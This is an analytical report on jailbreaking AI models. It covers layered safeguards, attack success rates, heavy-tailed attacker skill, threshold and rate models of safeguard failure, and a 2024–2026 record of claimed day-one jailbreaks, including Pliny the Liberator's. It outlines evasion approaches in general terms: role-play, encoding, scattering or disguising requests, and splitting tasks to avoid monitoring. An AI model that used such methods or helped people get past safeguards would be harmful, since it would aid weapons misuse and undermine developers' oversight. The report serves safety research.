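# Heavy-tailed skill among jailbreakers and the speed at which new AI models are broken

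## What a jailbreak is, and what it means for skill to be heavy-tailed

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets an AI model to give help that its safeguards are meant to block, such as instructions for making a nerve agent. A few people are skilled enough to break safeguards that almost no one else can, so a typical user's failure to break a safeguard is weak evidence of the safeguard's strength.

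*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. Anthropic ran a bounty programme on one of its protected systems, offering payment for reported weaknesses that met stated criteria. Participants sent 569,000 queries and found five serious weaknesses, but no single method that drew answers to all eight forbidden questions in the detail an unprotected model would give. Experts working outside the programme did find universal methods of breaking the system, with a lot of effort and the help of automated tools. Anyone who had looked only at the bounty results would have called the system unbroken. It is unclear whether the experts succeeded because they were more skilled, put in more hours or had better software.

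Both groups were red teamers, people who attack a system with permission in order to find its weaknesses. Most of what is known about jailbreaking skill comes from them and from a smaller number of people who attack models without permission and post the results.

### What stands between a user and a forbidden answer

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop harmful use of a model. Developers of the best-protected models use several, so that if one fails, another should still work.

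Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline certain requests, usually including known jailbreaks. Its weakness is that developers need specific examples of an attack before they can train against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likens the result to a game of cat and mouse, in which developers patch known attacks and attackers move on to new ones.

A classifier guard is a separate model that checks inputs or outputs and blocks those it flags as harmful. It can check a request before the main model answers, or monitor the answer as it is generated and stop it partway through. Cunningham and colleagues tested a newer design that checks the answer together with the request, because some answers look harmless on their own.

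Monitoring is slower. The developer checks records of past use for signs of abuse, closes accounts and fixes the weaknesses it finds. Anthropic also lists access controls, which limit who can use a model, among the layers around Claude Fable 5.

Each layer takes different techniques to get past. To get past refusal training, an attacker changes how the request looks to the model, for instance by setting it inside a role-play, claiming some authority for it or encoding it. The classifier guard is still running after that, as SecurityWeek noted in its coverage of a claimed jailbreak of Fable 5. To get past the guard, the attacker has to hide the harm from it too, broadly by scattering the request through harmless material or having the model answer in disguised language.

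The disguise makes the model's answers less accurate. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two attacks of this kind to Claude Opus 4, its accuracy on a set of hard science questions fell from 74 per cent to 49 per cent under one attack and to 32 per cent under the other. An attacker can therefore get past every filter and still receive incorrect answers about chemistry.

Monitoring continues no matter what the attacker types. Someone who sets off the classifiers hundreds of times while searching for a jailbreak may lose their account before finding one, so attackers try to look ordinary. One way is to break a harmful task into questions that each seem harmless.

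Researchers compare layers of protection by their attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed for a stated set of attempts and attackers. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) ran a random tenth of the queries from an earlier Anthropic bounty programme against a model with increasing protection. The rate was about 16 per cent with no safeguards, 14 per cent with refusal training, 2 per cent with an input classifier as well, and 0.5 per cent with classifiers on both inputs and outputs.

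Attacks on the model that refuses nothing succeeded only 16 per cent of the time, probably because the red teamers had altered their questions so much to get past the classifiers that even this model's answers no longer counted as harmful. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the company's summary of the work, reports results on another set of attempts, machine-generated attacks aimed at chemical-weapons questions. These succeeded 86 per cent of the time against a refusal-trained model and 4.4 per cent of the time once classifiers were added. The success rate against refusal training was therefore 14 per cent on one set and 86 per cent on the other, mainly because the attempts differed, though the model version and marking scheme did too. An attack success rate means little without a description of the attempts it covers.

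### One forbidden answer, or nearly all of them

A screenshot of a model giving a forbidden answer proves only that one request got through once. Sharma and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as a single strategy that works on the vast majority of harmful requests in a domain and yields detailed answers. They point out that it effectively removes the model's safeguards. Xander Davies, whose team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) attacks models on behalf of the government, likens it to a recipe that someone can use again and again (Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, a December 2025 talk).

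Testers set different thresholds for success, so the same attack could pass one test and fail another. Sharma and colleagues required answers to all ten of their test questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation FAR.AI, counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than 75 per cent of the test requests in at least one of five domains.

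The distinction matters most when causing harm takes many steps. Making a chemical weapon means acquiring materials, processing them, scaling up and more, and a novice needs help at each stage. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which an attacker must get through a series of steps. Their best-performing red teamer got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions, so they give the attacker a 60 per cent chance of a detailed answer at each step. If every step requires a detailed answer, the chance of getting through ten steps is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. With a universal jailbreak that works 95 per cent of the time, the chance is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent, which is about a hundred times higher.

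Real steps are neither independent nor equally hard, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge, and a partial answer is sometimes enough. These complications change the numbers but do not remove the effect. A novice also cannot tell a correct protocol from a plausible wrong one, and a method that works only occasionally does not show which answers are bad.

The argument fits weapons chemistry better than hacking, because a single answer that exposes a new flaw in widely used software could do serious damage by itself. Anthropic's draft scale for grading jailbreaks, which it published alongside the list of Fable 5's safeguards, accounts for this by letting assessors raise the grade for one sufficiently dangerous output, even when the technique behind it is narrow or unreliable.

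Narrow jailbreaks are common. Anthropic has written that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to them, and that someone will probably find universal ones. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says its testers had found a universal jailbreak in every system they had tried by the time it was published. The useful questions are therefore who can find a universal jailbreak and how much effort it takes.

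### Height and book sales

Human height has a thin-tailed distribution. Among a thousand adults, the tallest may be a fifth taller than average, and removing that person hardly changes the average. Book sales are heavy-tailed. Most titles sell a few hundred or a few thousand copies while a handful sell millions, so one bestseller in a random thousand titles can outsell the other 999 combined.

Book sales are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are common enough for a few cases to make up much of the total. Formally, a quantity *X* is heavy-tailed if P(*X* > *x*) falls more slowly than any exponential curve, so that for every positive λ the product e^(λ*x*) · P(*X* > *x*) has no upper bound. Researchers can't check that condition on a few hundred jailbreakers, but they can check how much of the total the top few people account for.

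In a heavy-tailed group, the mean and median can differ widely. Suppose a hundred people each spend ten hours attacking the same model. Ninety find nothing, nine find one jailbreak each, and one person finds 41. The mean is 0.5 jailbreaks per person, while the median is zero.

| Summary figure | Value | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0 | The typical attacker, who gets nowhere |
| Mean | 0.5 | Total finds divided by the number of people |
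| Maximum | 41 | The best attacker in the group |

One person made 82 per cent of the finds. Without that person, the mean drops from 0.5 to 0.09 and the median does not change. With heights, the mean, median or maximum would each give a fair idea of the other two. Here, a developer who knows only the median knows almost nothing about the maximum, which matters because one successful attacker is enough to break a safeguard. The maximum also depends on who was recruited. Another hundred recruits might include nobody like the top scorer, or someone several times better.

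### Skill, effort and publication

Everyone in the invented group worked for the same ten hours. That is rarely true in real records, so skill, effort and publication get mixed up. Skill is success per hour or per attempt, effort is the number of hours or attempts, and publication is who posts what they find.

The number of jailbreaks a person finds depends on time and luck as well as skill. If one person finds 40 in 800 hours and another finds two in four hours, the second is ten times as skilled, at one every two hours rather than one every twenty, but ranks far below the first by total. If the second person tells only the developer, they won't appear in the public record at all. And if a hundred equally able people each have a one per cent chance of success, on average one of them will succeed and will seem exceptionally skilled.

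Jailbreaking takes skill at handling language models, which is separate from knowledge of chemistry or computer security. Anthropic's draft scale scores the two on different axes. A highly skilled jailbreaker may not know whether a synthesis route the model provides would work.

Timm and colleagues come closest to measuring skill per attempt. They assembled a kit of 67 known jailbreak techniques and drew 1,000 combinations at random, subject to some basic rules. One experienced red teamer then built 500 combinations by hand from the same kit. Against SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5, 6 per cent of the random combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77 per cent of the expert's. Against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 2 per cent and 46 per cent. The expert did better mostly by sticking to techniques with a good track record, and succeeded in the same places as the random search.

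That gap is large even after controlling for the number of attempts. But the experiment compared one expert with chance, not with a human beginner, who might land anywhere between the two after an evening of reading forums. It also can't show how much skill matters on the hardest targets, because neither method found a universal jailbreak in Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, where an expert might be expected to have an advantage. AISI spent more than seven hours of expert time on one well-defended system and expected that a novice would need far longer, but this was an informed opinion, without a novice's time for comparison.

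Most of the other data measure effort. Sharma and colleagues used usage logs and participants' own reports to estimate that the 183 active participants in their bounty programme worked 4,720 hours in total, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The average is about 26 hours each, but a few people could easily have worked for weeks while many gave up after an afternoon. Cunningham and colleagues report serious weaknesses per thousand queries. This is a sensible way to compare two defences, but it pools everybody's queries, so a very good attacker and a very persistent one look alike. Counts of winners have the same limitation. In Anthropic's public challenge of February 2025, 339 people passed the first level and four passed the eighth, but these counts do not show how long any of them worked.

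The rest of the data measure what jailbreakers publish. The best-known jailbreaker, who goes by Pliny the Liberator, is well known because he posts his jailbreaks of new models. Davies complains that the public evidence conflicts, with every model looking easy to break on social media and very hard to break in some company papers. Both can be accurate for the same model. On one that his team tested, a jailbreak for biological misuse took around five hours, and a jailbreak for other kinds of harm took about ten minutes. Someone who wants to post quickly will look for the ten-minute kind, while a red teamer under contract may find the five-hour kind, report it to the developer and post nothing.

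## How the spread of attacker skill determines when a safeguard fails

How long a safeguard lasts depends on both how well its developer built it and who attacks it. Two simple mathematical models describe this. In the threshold model, an attacker either has enough skill to break the safeguard or does not, so only the most skilled attacker matters, and the group's average skill is nearly useless for predicting when the safeguard will fail. In the rate model, attackers find jailbreaks at different speeds and everyone's work counts, so average skill is decisive.

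### The best of N attackers

Suppose every attacker has a skill score, and a safeguard of difficulty *h* fails if anyone scores above *h*. Let *p* be the share of potential attackers who score that high. One attacker picked at random fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *N* attackers picked independently all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*. So

P(safeguard fails) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If one person in 500 is good enough, a group of 20 breaks the safeguard about 4 per cent of the time, and a group of 1,000 does so 86 per cent of the time. *Extreme value statistics of correlated random variables* (Majumdar, Pal and Schehr, 2019), a review of the mathematics of maximums and minimums, shows that the formula holds for any spread of skill. But the spread determines how quickly *p* falls as the developer raises *h*.

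Suppose two populations both have an average score of 3. In the first, scores follow a normal distribution, the bell curve that roughly fits human height, with a standard deviation of 1. In the second, they follow a Pareto distribution, a common heavy-tailed distribution, with a lowest score of 1 and a share *x*^(−1.5) of people scoring above any score *x*. Half of the second population scores below 1.6, but about three people in a thousand score above 50.

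The best of 1,000 people from the normal population is, on average, 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, a score of 6.2. For the Pareto population, the expected best score among *N* people is approximately *N*^(1/1.5) × Γ(1/3). Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions, and Γ(1/3) is about 2.68. For 1,000 people, this is 100 × 2.68, or 268.

| Number of attackers | Expected best score, normal | Expected best score, Pareto |
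|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.9 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 6.2 | 268 |
| 1,000,000 | 7.9 | about 26,800 |

A few groups with extremely high best scores pull up the Pareto averages. In half of all groups of 1,000, the best score is below 128, which is still about twenty times the best score in the normal population.

According to Majumdar and colleagues, the best score among *N* attackers grows in proportion to *N*^(1/α) if skill has a power-law tail with exponent α, but very slowly, roughly as √(2 ln *N*), if skill is normally distributed. Going from 1,000 attackers to 10,000 adds about 0.6 to the best normal score and multiplies the best Pareto score by 4.6. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) warns that a safeguard can become less effective after public release because a much larger pool of people can then look for ways around it. If skill is normally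 distributed, the best of 1,000 members of the public is only slightly better than the best of 20 testers, and a modest safety margin covers the difference. If skill follows the Pareto distribution, the best member of the public is about 13 times better than the best tester.

Strengthening a safeguard also reduces its chance of failure by less when attacker skill has a heavy tail. A safeguard of difficulty 6.2 fails about half the time against 1,000 attackers whose skill is normally distributed, as does one of difficulty 128 against 1,000 attackers whose skill follows a Pareto distribution. If the developer makes each safeguard a fifth more difficult, the chance of failure drops to less than 1 per cent in the normal case but only to 41 per cent in the Pareto case.

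The skill scale, however, is invented. Taking the logarithm of the difficulty and every Pareto score does not change who succeeds, but it removes the heavy tail. "Heavy-tailed skill" therefore means something only on a scale with real units, such as jailbreaks per hour or the amount of developer work needed to keep someone out. Without such units, the threshold model needs only *p*, the share of people who can break this safeguard.

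Researchers can measure prompts in a real unit, the probability that a given prompt draws a harmful answer. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict the most effective prompt among 10,000 to 90,000 machine-written ones after seeing only 100 to 1,000 of them. On Claude models from 2024, fitting a curve to the whole sample underestimated the most effective prompt 72 per cent of the time, while extrapolating from the ten most effective prompts in the sample underestimated it 34 per cent of the time. The typical prompt was a poor guide to the most effective one, although a forecast built on ten prompts depends heavily on which ten turn up. Unlike human attackers, these prompts also did not adapt to the model's replies, so the method might do worse with people.

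### Adding up everyone's work

In the rate model, attacker *i* finds jailbreaks at a constant average rate of *r*ᵢ a day. The chance that this person has found nothing after *t* days is e^(−*r*ᵢ*t*). If the attackers work independently, the chance that nobody has found anything is the product of these terms, e^(−*Rt*), where *R* is the sum of all the rates. The time to the first jailbreak therefore follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1/*R* days.

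*R* is the number of attackers multiplied by their mean rate, so for a given number of attackers, the mean determines the expected time to the first jailbreak. A thousand people with a mean rate of 0.001 jailbreaks a day will take one day on average, however unequal they are. This is an exception to the warning that averages mislead in heavy-tailed groups. But the mean is hard to estimate, because the median is a poor guide to it and a small sample can easily miss the few highly skilled attackers who raise it most.

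Consider two populations of 1,000 people. In population A, each person finds an average of 0.001 jailbreaks a day, or about one every three years. In population B, one person finds an average of one a day and the other 999 never find any.

| | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rate per person per day | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Median rate per person per day | 0.001 | 0 |
| Chance that the whole population finds a jailbreak on day one | 63% | 63% |
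| Chance that 20 random testers find one in 30 days | 45% | 2% |
| Chance that 20 random testers find one in 365 days | 99.9% | 2% |

The rates add up to one a day in both populations, so both have a 1 − e^(−1), or 63 per cent, chance of a jailbreak on the first day. Suppose the developer has 20 people, picked at random, test the safeguard for 30 days beforehand. In A, their 600 person-days at 0.001 a day should produce 0.6 jailbreaks on average, which gives a 1 − e^(−0.6), or 45 per cent, chance of finding at least one. In B, they succeed only if they include the one capable person, which happens 2 per cent of the time. Keeping the same 20 people at work for a year makes success almost certain in A but no more likely in B.

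The average panel finds 0.6 jailbreaks in B too, but 98 panels in 100 find none and the other two find about 30 each. A developer who runs one panel will therefore almost certainly find no jailbreaks, although running hundreds would give the right mean.

Population B contains exactly one expert. If instead each of the 1,000 attackers had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being such an expert, the average rate across many such groups would still be 0.001, but 37 per cent of the groups would have no expert and would never break the safeguard. The chance of a jailbreak on day one would fall from 63 to 47 per cent. So the expected time depends on the mean rate of the people who attack, which can be very different from the mean rate in the public they come from.

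An attacker's daily rate depends on both skill and effort, and the public record also depends on what attackers publish. If the expert in B posts only one find in ten, chosen at random, the first public jailbreak takes ten days on average instead of one. Anyone who judges the safeguard by public posts will then think it is ten times stronger than it is.

### How well the assumptions hold

The constant rate comes from engineering, where it describes how often a machine or program fails. *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues, 1993) asked whether it could also describe break-ins. It argued that break-ins should be measured against the attacker's effort rather than calendar time, because a system that nobody attacks can go unbroken indefinitely. If every attempt has the same small chance of success, and attempts depend little on one another,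 the effort needed for the first success approximately follows an exponential distribution. *Time-to-Compromise Model for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation* (McQueen, Boyer and colleagues, 2005) made the expected time to a break-in depend on the attacker's skill level and the system's known weaknesses.

Asking a model the same forbidden question repeatedly comes close to meeting these conditions. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 313 harmful requests and no jailbreak added. Llama-3.1-8B, a small openly available model, gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of the requests when asked once, and to 74 per cent at least once in 10,000 tries. This required persistence but no jailbreaking skill. The experiment had no classifier guard or account bans, either of which would make it much harder to try the same request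 10,000 times without being stopped.

Littlewood and colleagues pointed out that attackers drop approaches that have failed, learn about the system and eventually invent attacks they had not imagined at the start. Jonsson and Olovsson (1997), in *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior*, used data from break-in experiments to suggest that attackers first learn about the system, then try standard attacks and finally have to innovate. Jonsson and Olovsson expected a low chance of success while attackers were learning or innovating. During the standard phase, the times between break-ins were exponentially distributed, as the rate model requires. In one such experiment, the attackers were undergraduates and the system was an ordinary computer network (*Security intrusion process*, 1997). If jailbreaking is similar, a constant rate fits someone working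 through known techniques on a new model better than it fits a beginner or an expert who has run out of known techniques.

Both models also assume that attackers are independent, which is false if they read the same forums. Suppose the 1,000 Pareto attackers are 50 circles of 20 people, and everyone in a circle has the same skill because they know the same tricks. The expected best score drops from 268 to about 36, because there are in effect only 50 attackers. Majumdar and colleagues show that the maximum of weakly correlated scores still follows the standard laws, but few exact results exist for strongly correlated ones.

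Sharing can also speed up the search. Littlewood and colleagues give the example of an attacker who has tried some of a fixed list of passwords without success. The list of remaining passwords is now shorter, which can help the next person. Jailbreakers who post their failures may help each other in the same way. It is hard to say in general whether shared habits slow a crowd down more than shared information speeds it up.

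Developers change safeguards while attacks are under way. The hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' paper updates its models every 24 hours, using jailbreaks that its classifiers have caught or that people have reported. Each update raises *h* or lowers some of the rates, so a calculation based on the first day soon goes out of date. An update can also block many known jailbreaks at once if they exploit the same weakness. Littlewood and colleagues count only the first break-in through each weakness, since later ones can take very little effort. If the expert in B finds 30 jailbreaks in a month and 29 are variations on the first, a rate of one a day greatly overstates how quickly this person could find jailbreaks after a patch.

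Neither A nor B determines whether the person who breaks one AI model is likely to break the next. If everyone has an equal rate, as in A, the same person will be first on two consecutive releases only once in a thousand times. If B's expert keeps the same advantage on every new model, that person will be first every time. Repeated firsts are therefore good evidence of a lasting difference between people, although the difference could lie in free time, early access or eagerness to post. If each AI model instead has a different expert, skill could be extremely uneven on every release and different people would still be first.

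The last assumption, random selection, is the least realistic. Littlewood and colleagues note that people attack for money, satisfaction, revenge or curiosity. Some stay away because they fear detection. Those who expect to succeed are probably more likely to try, so a crowd of volunteers may have a higher mean rate than the public. Developers do not recruit testers at random either. In B, a developer who knew whom to hire would raise the chance of finding a jailbreak in a month from 2 per cent to nearly 100.

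Clymer and colleagues propose a test in which developers hire red teamers with proven ability, pay them well for success and record a separate curve for each, showing how many harmful requests the person gets answered for a given amount of time. Separate curves preserve differences that a pooled average would hide. Their safety argument requires red teamers to be more competent, on average, than the novices who might misuse the model. A panel could easily meet that requirement and still contain nobody as good as the best outsider, which matters if that outsider publishes. Clymer and colleagues partly address this by continuing the tests after release and letting the red team search the internet for jailbreaks or buy them.

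### Best-shot and total-effort contests

Economists make a similar distinction among projects that many people contribute to. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian builds on work by Jack Hirshleifer and illustrates the distinction with the defence of a city. The defence is a total-effort problem if the city has one wall whose strength depends on the sum of all the builders' work. It is a best-shot problem if there are several walls and only the highest matters, and a weakest-link problem if there is one wall that is only as good as its lowest point.

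Among attackers, the shared result is a working jailbreak, which anyone can use once somebody posts it. The threshold model describes a best-shot contest, since only the highest score counts, while the rate model describes a total-effort contest, since everyone's rates are added together. Which model fits jailbreaking depends on whether enough weak attempts can replace a good one.

Against some models, many random attempts can substitute for an expert's. In the FAR.AI experiment, one of the expert's attempts was worth about 13 random ones against Grok 4.5 and about 23 against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Success against these models depends on total effort, with the expert's attempts counting for more. Neither approach yielded a universal jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so no such ratio can be calculated for them. Anthropic's bounty programme looks more like a best-shot contest, in which the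 best attempt determines the outcome. Outside experts found universal jailbreaks that the participants did not, though better tools and longer hours may partly explain this.

The most plausible answer combines A and B. People whose skill is below the threshold find no jailbreaks, and people above it find them at a rate that depends on their skill and the hours they spend. Against a weak safeguard, most people are above the threshold and their efforts add up, as in A. As the developer strengthens the safeguard, more people fall below the threshold and the population comes to look like B.

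A few people can find all the jailbreaks of a strong safeguard even when skill has a thin tail. If 1,000 attackers have normally distributed skill scores with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, a safeguard of difficulty 6 stops all but one or two of them on average, and those one or two find every jailbreak. So when a few people find nearly all the jailbreaks of a very strong safeguard, that is weak evidence that skill is heavy-tailed. It is good evidence that few people can break that safeguard, which is what its developer most needs to know.

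Motivation can also concentrate the finds among a few people. In Varian's analysis, under either total effort or best shot, the person with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work and everyone else free-rides, even if the gap between first and second place is tiny. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested this kind of prediction with human subjects and found, as theory suggested, that free riding was greatest in best-shot contests. By the same reasoning, many capable jailbreakers may not bother with a new model because they expect somebody else to post a jailbreak soon. The few who do the work could be only slightly more skilled than the rest, or could just enjoy it more. Free riding is less tempting when a bounty programme or an audience rewards whoever is first, because a person who waits gets no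 reward.

Varian also considers a defender and an attacker who each choose how hard to work. If the defender's costs are lower than the attacker's, relative to what each has at stake, the defender does just enough to make the attacker give up. If the attacker has the advantage, the defender has to work at full capacity and the attacker keeps going. Varian's example has one attacker, but a public release exposes a model to thousands, whose costs and motives vary widely. A safeguard strong enough to make the typical attacker quit may be far too weak to stop someone who finds jailbreaks easily and would do it for fun.

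## How soon new models have been publicly jailbroken, 2024 to 2026

Since 2024, people have claimed to have jailbroken several major AI models within a day of release. These claims are fairly good evidence that outsiders can quickly get some forbidden answers out of a new model. They are much weaker evidence that few people can do it, because nobody records how many others tried, how long they worked or how many failed.

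The table gives the time to first public jailbreak, measured from a model's release to the earliest reported claim, whether or not the claimant proved it.

| Model | Released | Earliest reported claim | Claimant | What the claimant reported | Outside confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 13 May 2024, about 10:30 am Pacific | 2:29 pm the same day | Pliny the Liberator | A prompt that lifted ChatGPT's restrictions | Partial: OpenAI patched it |
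| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | By 6 August 2025 | Within hours | Pliny the Liberator | Instructions for methamphetamine, petrol bombs, VX and malware | None known |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 7 August 2025 | Within 24 hours | NeuralTrust, a security company | Instructions for a petrol bomb | None known, though a second company claimed a different jailbreak |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 6 February 2026, according to the claimant | 11 February, for a jailbreak said to have taken 30 minutes | AIM Intelligence, a security company | Instructions for sarin, smallpox and anthrax | None known |
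| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | June 2026 | Within two days | Pliny the Liberator | A way around the model's safety layer | Anthropic disputed the claim |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 3 September 2026 | Within 24 hours | An unnamed researcher | Not specified | None known |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | September 2026 | None found in a brief search | – | – | – |

Most of these models are in the table because somebody claimed a jailbreak and a reporter or publicist wrote about it, so the table can't show what share of new models people break on the first day. The blank row for Opus 5.5 is weak evidence that nobody jailbroke it, since a post on LinkedIn or in a private chat group is easy to miss. The absence of Google's Gemini 4 Argon and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 is no evidence that they withstood attack. Even FAR.AI's random search found universal jailbreaks of Grok 4.5.

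### What the times measure

GPT-4o has the most precisely reported time from release to public jailbreak. VentureBeat (2024) reported that OpenAI released the model at around 10:30 am and that Pliny posted a working prompt about four hours later.

The time taken to jailbreak gpt-oss is less certain. Gülen (2025), in *New OpenAI models are jailbreaked on day 1*, gives 7 August as the release date and reports that Pliny broke the models within hours. But the post from Pliny that Gülen reproduces is dated 6 August, so OpenAI must have released the models before the date Gülen gives. The jailbreak could have taken hours, or a day or more.

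The 30 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from a press release, AIM Intelligence's *Leading AI Model Claude Opus 4.6 Bypassed in 30 Minutes* (2026). The Seoul-based company announced the jailbreak five days after the date it gives for the model's release, and outsiders cannot check what happened in the first half hour. It is also unclear from the wording whether the team succeeded 30 minutes after the release or after 30 minutes of work, which could have started at any time. AIM Intelligence also said it had neutralised the filters of Google's Gemini 3 Pro in under five minutes, which is probably working time rather than time since the model's release.

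The claim that a researcher broke GPT-6 Astra within 24 hours of its release is known only from AGI Agent's newsletter, *LLM Daily* (2026). The newsletter linked to a LinkedIn post and a Reddit discussion, but did not name the researcher or describe the forbidden answers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day, claimed that Astra resisted jailbreaks better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in both OpenAI's own tests and external ones. Both claims could be true, because a model can resist far more attacks than its predecessor and still be broken on its first day.

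Testers find some jailbreaks before a model is public. Penligent, a security company that summarised OpenAI's safety documents, reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round of testing up to the launch of GPT-5.6. AISI developed some of them within hours, although its testers had much deeper access to the system than ordinary users do. OpenAI reproduced the attacks and added defences against them. The time to the first public jailbreak of a model like this depends on who rediscovers such a method, or finds another, and decides to post it.

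Elapsed time also doesn't measure how much work people did. If 1,200 people had attacked GPT-4o continuously for the four hours between its release and Pliny's post, their combined hours would have roughly equalled those of all the participants in Anthropic's earlier bounty programme. Nobody knows how many people were trying that afternoon, so the total effort could have been one person's short session or could have included thousands of hours of failed attempts by others.

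### What people counted as a jailbreak

NeuralTrust's claim to have jailbroken GPT-5 rests on one forbidden answer. According to *Prompts behind the day one GPT-5 jailbreak* (Çelebi, 2025), the company's researchers got the model to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail. Such instructions are not hard to find elsewhere, and the result does not show that the same method would get useful help with a harder or more dangerous task.

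VentureBeat reported that Pliny's GPT-4o prompt let users generate explicit lyrics and have the model attempt a diagnosis from an X-ray image. OpenAI's rules blocked both at the time, but neither is closely related to the catastrophic uses that the strongest safeguards are meant to prevent. Pliny's gpt-oss screenshots are more worrying because they include instructions for VX, a nerve agent.

None of these claims has enough evidence to establish a universal jailbreak. Pliny's four gpt-oss examples span several domains, but one answer about VX does not show whether the method would work on other questions about nerve agents. AIM Intelligence called its approach to Opus 4.6 "near-universal" and named a few topics. Results on a fixed set of questions, showing how many the model answered and in how much detail, would have been far more informative.

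Screenshots also can't show that an answer is correct. Claimants have a good reason not to publish a full nerve agent recipe, but readers then have to trust them that the jailbreak worked and that it matters. For gpt-oss, there is some evidence on how much it matters. Gülen reported that OpenAI had deliberately trained the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and that its safety advisers had concluded the models still fell short of its high-risk threshold. OpenAI was assessing its own product, but if it was right, even a complete jailbreak of gpt-oss would give an attacker limited help.

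Independent confirmation is scarce. OpenAI's patch is good evidence that the GPT-4o prompt worked, since the company had little reason to block a prompt that did nothing. The CERT Coordination Center, a Carnegie Mellon University organisation that catalogues security flaws, also published a notice, *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025). It describes two jailbreaks that affected several AI services, one of which involved asking the model to imagine a fictional scenario. The notice is more credible than a vendor's announcement of its own success, but it doesn't record how quickly anyone broke a new release.

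The industry has begun to develop a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Kumari, in *Explained*, describes a framework from the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The framework's first version covers cybersecurity safeguards, so it could help readers compare claims about malware, but it was not designed for claims about sarin or smallpox.

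### Who gains from a quick claim

Companies that sell protection for AI systems made two of the claims in the table. One of them, AIM Intelligence, sells automated red teaming and filters that operate while a model is running, and it warns in its press release that developers' own safeguards are failing. Its claim could still be true, but the company has a reason to attack a famous model, choose alarming subjects and advertise the shortest time it can defend. A company would also be unlikely to issue a press release about failing to break a new model.

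SPLX, the second company to claim a jailbreak of GPT-5, also compared it with the older GPT-4o. Security Boulevard's *It Took a Day for SPLX, NeuralTrust to Jailbreak OpenAI’s GPT-5* (2025) reported that SPLX found GPT-4o safer. With prompts hardened against attack, GPT-4o scored 97 per cent and GPT-5 scored 55 per cent, according to a summary by the United Nations University (UNU). These figures are more useful than a screenshot because SPLX gave both models the same tests. They suggest that GPT-5 was an unusually easy target when it came out, at least for the attacks SPLX chose. UNU also suggests that better reasoning can widen the gap between what a model can do and how well its developer can control it, but two models are too few to support that, especially since they differ in many other ways.

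People who post jailbreaks gain followers, and a reputation may help them find paid work. They also tend to leave out their failures, which can make a group of unreliable attackers look reliable. Suppose ten people attack every new model on its first day, each succeeding 30 per cent of the time, independently of the others, and posting only the successes. The chance that at least one succeeds on a given model is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97 per cent. Anyone following all ten would see nearly every model broken on day one but would not see that each person usually fails.

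### Pliny the Liberator

This explanation fits a crowd better than it fits Pliny, who has succeeded repeatedly under one name. Gülen wrote that by August 2025 Pliny had spent about a year and a half jailbreaking nearly every major OpenAI release within hours or days. He has also attacked models from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. If he had a 30 per cent chance of breaking each model, the chance of breaking ten in a row would be about six in a million. Luck is a poor explanation for his record, even allowing for some failures he did not post. Either he is unusually good or the models were easy for anyone who made a serious attempt.

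In a 2024 interview with VentureBeat, given under a pseudonym, he said he had started jailbreaking about nine months earlier, with no previous experience. That doesn't quite fit with VentureBeat's statement that he launched a Discord community for jailbreakers in May 2023, a year before GPT-4o came out. By either account, he seems to have gone from beginner to breaking a flagship model on release day in not much more than a year. This is evidence that at least one person could learn the skill quickly, without formal training in attacking language models, but it is unknown how many others could do the same.

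Pliny attributed his success to creativity, pattern-spotting, practice, broad knowledge and strong intuition. He also described himself as "obsessively persistent" and said that being told he couldn't do something motivated him. It is unclear from the interview how much of his success came from skill and how much from effort, and he gave no figures for the hours he spends on a model or the number of attempts he makes.

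When Pliny meets a new model, he routinely explores whether it will play a role, how it writes poems or songs, whether it can translate or decode text, and what hidden instructions its developer may have given it. Someone who has done this dozens of times will probably know where to look for weaknesses in the next model. Gülen reported that Pliny's gpt-oss jailbreak used the same basic approach as his earlier ones for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Pliny wrote that it "took some tweakin", which suggests he was adapting an old method.

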